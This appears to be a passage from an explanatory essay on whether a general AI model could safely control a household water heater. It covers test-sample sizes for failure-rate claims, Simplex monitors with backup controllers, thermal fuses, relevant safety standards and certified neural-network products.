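A manufacturer that wants to support a claim that its failure rate is below one in a million needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the manufacturer needs about 4.7 million in total. After any significant change to the model, it has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

Running the trials is fairly quick. At two seconds per request, 100 copies of the heater's computer would finish all three million in under 17 hours. Judging the answers is harder, because software can flag every target above 50°C but can't determine whether the owner wanted the water that hot. If people spent 30 seconds on each answer, the work would take 25,000 hours and cost $500,000 at $20 an hour.

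A bigger difficulty is that the trials may not be independent. Suppose the manufacturer has a language model write 3,000 versions of each of 1,000 requests. If all the versions of a request succeed or fail together, the test counts as only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The sample also has to resemble what owners will really say. Even a perfectly representative sample would not account for an attacker, who looks for the one sentence in a million that fails.

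Even a rate of one in a million may not be low enough, because the fleet of ten million heaters would still make up to 100 dangerous mistakes a day. To support a claim of fewer than one a year across the fleet, the manufacturer would need about 110 billion trials without a dangerous mistake.

Testing alone would be just as impractical for ordinary safety hardware. Showing that the ultrasonic sensor meets its target would take 20 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 1,000 sensors running for more than two years. Engineers instead calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the known failure rates of the components and an analysis of what each failure does. They have no equivalent calculation for a trained model's mistakes.

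### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can avoid the need to prove a complex controller safe by putting a simple one in reserve. This is the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It works like this:

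1. The complex controller, which may be a general model, proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the equipment is still in its safe region, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can reliably recover.
3. If it is, the action goes ahead. If the equipment is about to leave the region, the simple controller takes over.

Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The model can output any command, but its commands reach the hardware only while the safety conditions hold. A milder version, called shielding, rejects or modifies individual unsafe actions and leaves the model in control.

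In the water heater, the monitor has to act before the water reaches its limit. Suppose the limit is 65°C. The sensor may read 1 degree too low, the water can warm by 0.24 degrees in a ten-second cycle, and the hot element adds perhaps another 0.5 degrees after it switches off:

switching temperature = 65 − 1 − 0.24 − 0.5 = 63.26°C

The firmware would therefore take control at 63°C and whenever the model missed a cycle's deadline. Below that temperature, the model could set the heater to any power.

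The drawback is that the model can no longer use those two degrees. This hardly matters for a heater, but a cautious estimate of the safe region can hold back a high-performance controller, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their design for mobile robots has several simple controllers and calculates the safe region to suit the circumstances. It stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

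A water heater is also an easy case because switching it off is nearly always safe. A drone in flight has to hover or land instead, and whether it can depends on its speed, tilt and height. A household robot carrying a pan of hot oil cannot safely cut the power to its arms.

### The thermal fuse

A simpler safeguard is the thermal fuse that the computer engineer saw in a tankless water heater. The heater's designer worried that a faulty microcontroller might leave the heating element on. The fuse breaks the circuit when it gets too hot. It contains no software and responds directly to heat, so it would work even if the microcontroller and the temperature sensor both failed.

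Liron replied that the fuse would have been worth adding even if a simpler electronic circuit had controlled the element. This is probably true, and the fuse would also be useful with a general model because its protection does not depend on what controls the element.

But a fuse prevents only one kind of accident. A fuse that breaks the circuit at 90°C won't stop a model from choosing 60°C for a bath, or from keeping the tank at 40°C for weeks to save energy. *Legionella* bacteria, which can cause a severe form of pneumonia, multiply in water at 40°C. The firmware could prevent this by regularly heating the tank to 60°C, but only if someone had put the hazard on the list.

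A Simplex monitor has the same limitation, and it also depends on its sensors. If a temperature sensor comes loose and reads 30°C, the monitor will let the model keep heating. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem in self-driving cars. If the vision system misses a pedestrian, later software may reason correctly from the false assumption that nobody is in the street.

A second copy of the same model would be a poor monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that ordinary duplication leaves a system vulnerable to design faults that the copies share, which are common in learned components. *GURU* cites the nuclear industry, where engineers regard software faults shared by every copy as the main threat to backup systems and defend against them with different designs.

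Some wrong actions are physically safe. A model might heat an empty house for a week, or have only lukewarm water ready when guests arrive. No temperature limit would catch these mistakes. A manufacturer may accept them in a low-stakes device, but still needs ordinary product testing to keep them rare enough for customers to accept.

### Standards and certified products in 2026

Carmakers have the most developed standard for AI in safety functions, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It covers the whole life of a machine-learning system, including the choice of data and monitoring on the road, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024). ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

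TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German testing company, completed its first certification under this standard in August. The certification covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, so it is evidence that the centre has a sound method, not that any particular car is safe.

For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), or TR 5469, describes methods but sets no requirements. It distinguishes three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for all three, for use alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC recorded that comments on a draft of its third part closed in April 2026, and Kurzidem and colleagues wrote that month that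 nobody could use the standard yet. Aviation bodies are also still writing their standards.

The household standards are changing more slowly. A draft amendment to IEC 60730-1, *Automatic electrical controls*, went to a vote in early 2026 and deals mainly with insulation and terminology.

Certified products with learned components exist. General Monitors' *FL4000H Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detector* (2024) describes a device for oil refineries and similar sites that uses a neural network to detect whether infrared light comes from a flame. The device is rated "SIL 3 Suitable" under IEC 61508 and checks its window and circuits every two minutes. According to a General Monitors announcement from the time, an earlier version was approved for hazardous environments in 2006.

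Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certificate for a camera that stops machines when it detects a person. Yet a year later, Kurzidem and colleagues wrote that technical and legal obstacles still prevented the use of AI in safety-critical settings. These accounts may differ partly because SIL 1 is the lowest safety integrity level.

Both products are narrow controllers. The flame detector has only two possible outputs and a fixed set of sensors, so engineers can test it against fires, welding arcs and hot pipes. These certificates show that a trained network can be part of a safety function, but they are weak evidence that a general model could pass the same assessment.

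### Why the narrow controller stays

A manufacturer can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the general model out of the safety function. If separate firmware enforces the temperature limits, the model's part of the product is Class A. Class A needs no functional safety evaluation, so the manufacturer can update the model without revising the safety case. If the model has to prevent overheating, its part becomes Class B, and every significant update needs new safety evidence.

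Separation is also cheaper. A second microcontroller costs less than $1, so adding one to 100,000 heaters would cost less than $100,000. Having people check three million answers would cost $500,000 for each new version of the model.

The 2025 amendment to IEC 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances, defines "software separation". IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025) gives two examples: separate processors, or one processor with properly separated routines and dedicated memory. For appliances that communicate over public networks, the amendment requires the communication functions to be separated from safety-critical software, as the testing institute SIQ explains in *Issued Amendment IEC 60335-1:2020/A1:2025* (2026). A cloud model's commands arrive through the communication functions, so they would have to be kept separate from the safety-critical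 software.

Safety assurance gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep a narrow controller beneath a general model, even if the model becomes cheap and fast enough to run the control loop. This reason does not apply to the narrow code above the controller, such as timers, menus and fixed command lists. That code is usually Class A, so a manufacturer can replace it without a new safety evaluation.

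This arrangement works only when a simple rule can detect the danger. A temperature limit is enough for a tank of water, but no simple rule can reliably recognize a child in front of a robot. Household robots will probably need learned recognizers within their safety functions, though these could be narrow ones like Invanta's.

### Unusual situations

Fixed rules have safety problems too, because they cover only what their designers foresaw. New Equipment Digest's *Innovative Multi-Spectral IR Flame Detector With Neural Network Technology* (2006) described flame detectors with expert-written rules as prone to false alarms from reflected sunlight and welding. The article was publicity for the neural-network detector, but the weakness is plausible. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a similar limitation in factory robots, whose mostly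 fixed programs cannot adjust to variations in material quality.

A general model might do better because it has learned about far more situations than any designer could list. The Toyota team's robot policies, for example, benefited most from broad pretraining when conditions changed. Liron expects general AI to outperform both people and narrower systems at jobs such as driving a bus. The engineer again raised debugging, objecting that people would have no way to trace the cause of a crash and could only send the AI back to "driving school" to practise that scenario.

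If a general model had fewer accidents than a narrow controller, refusing to use it because nobody could explain the remaining ones would lead to avoidable deaths. But the manufacturer would need evidence of the lower accident rate, and measuring the rate of rare accidents takes an enormous number of trials. Buses have accidents often enough that a large fleet would provide useful data, but dangerous failures of water heaters are so rare that a new controller could be several times worse for years before anyone noticed.

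A manufacturer can use some of a general model's breadth without relying on the model. At design time, engineers can use it to look for hazards they have missed. If they learn this way that a loose sensor would read too low, they can add a rule that switches off the heating element when the reading has not risen after five minutes at full power.

In the finished heater, a general model could also serve as an extra monitor that can switch the element off but never on. It might detect an odd combination of readings that no rule covers. Its mistakes could not cause overheating, but they could leave the owner without hot water. If the model ran every ten seconds and wrongly switched the heater off once in every 10,000 checks, it would do so about 315 times a year. Hourly checks would reduce this to about once a year, but the ordinary firmware and the fuse would have to catch any fault that arose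 between checks.
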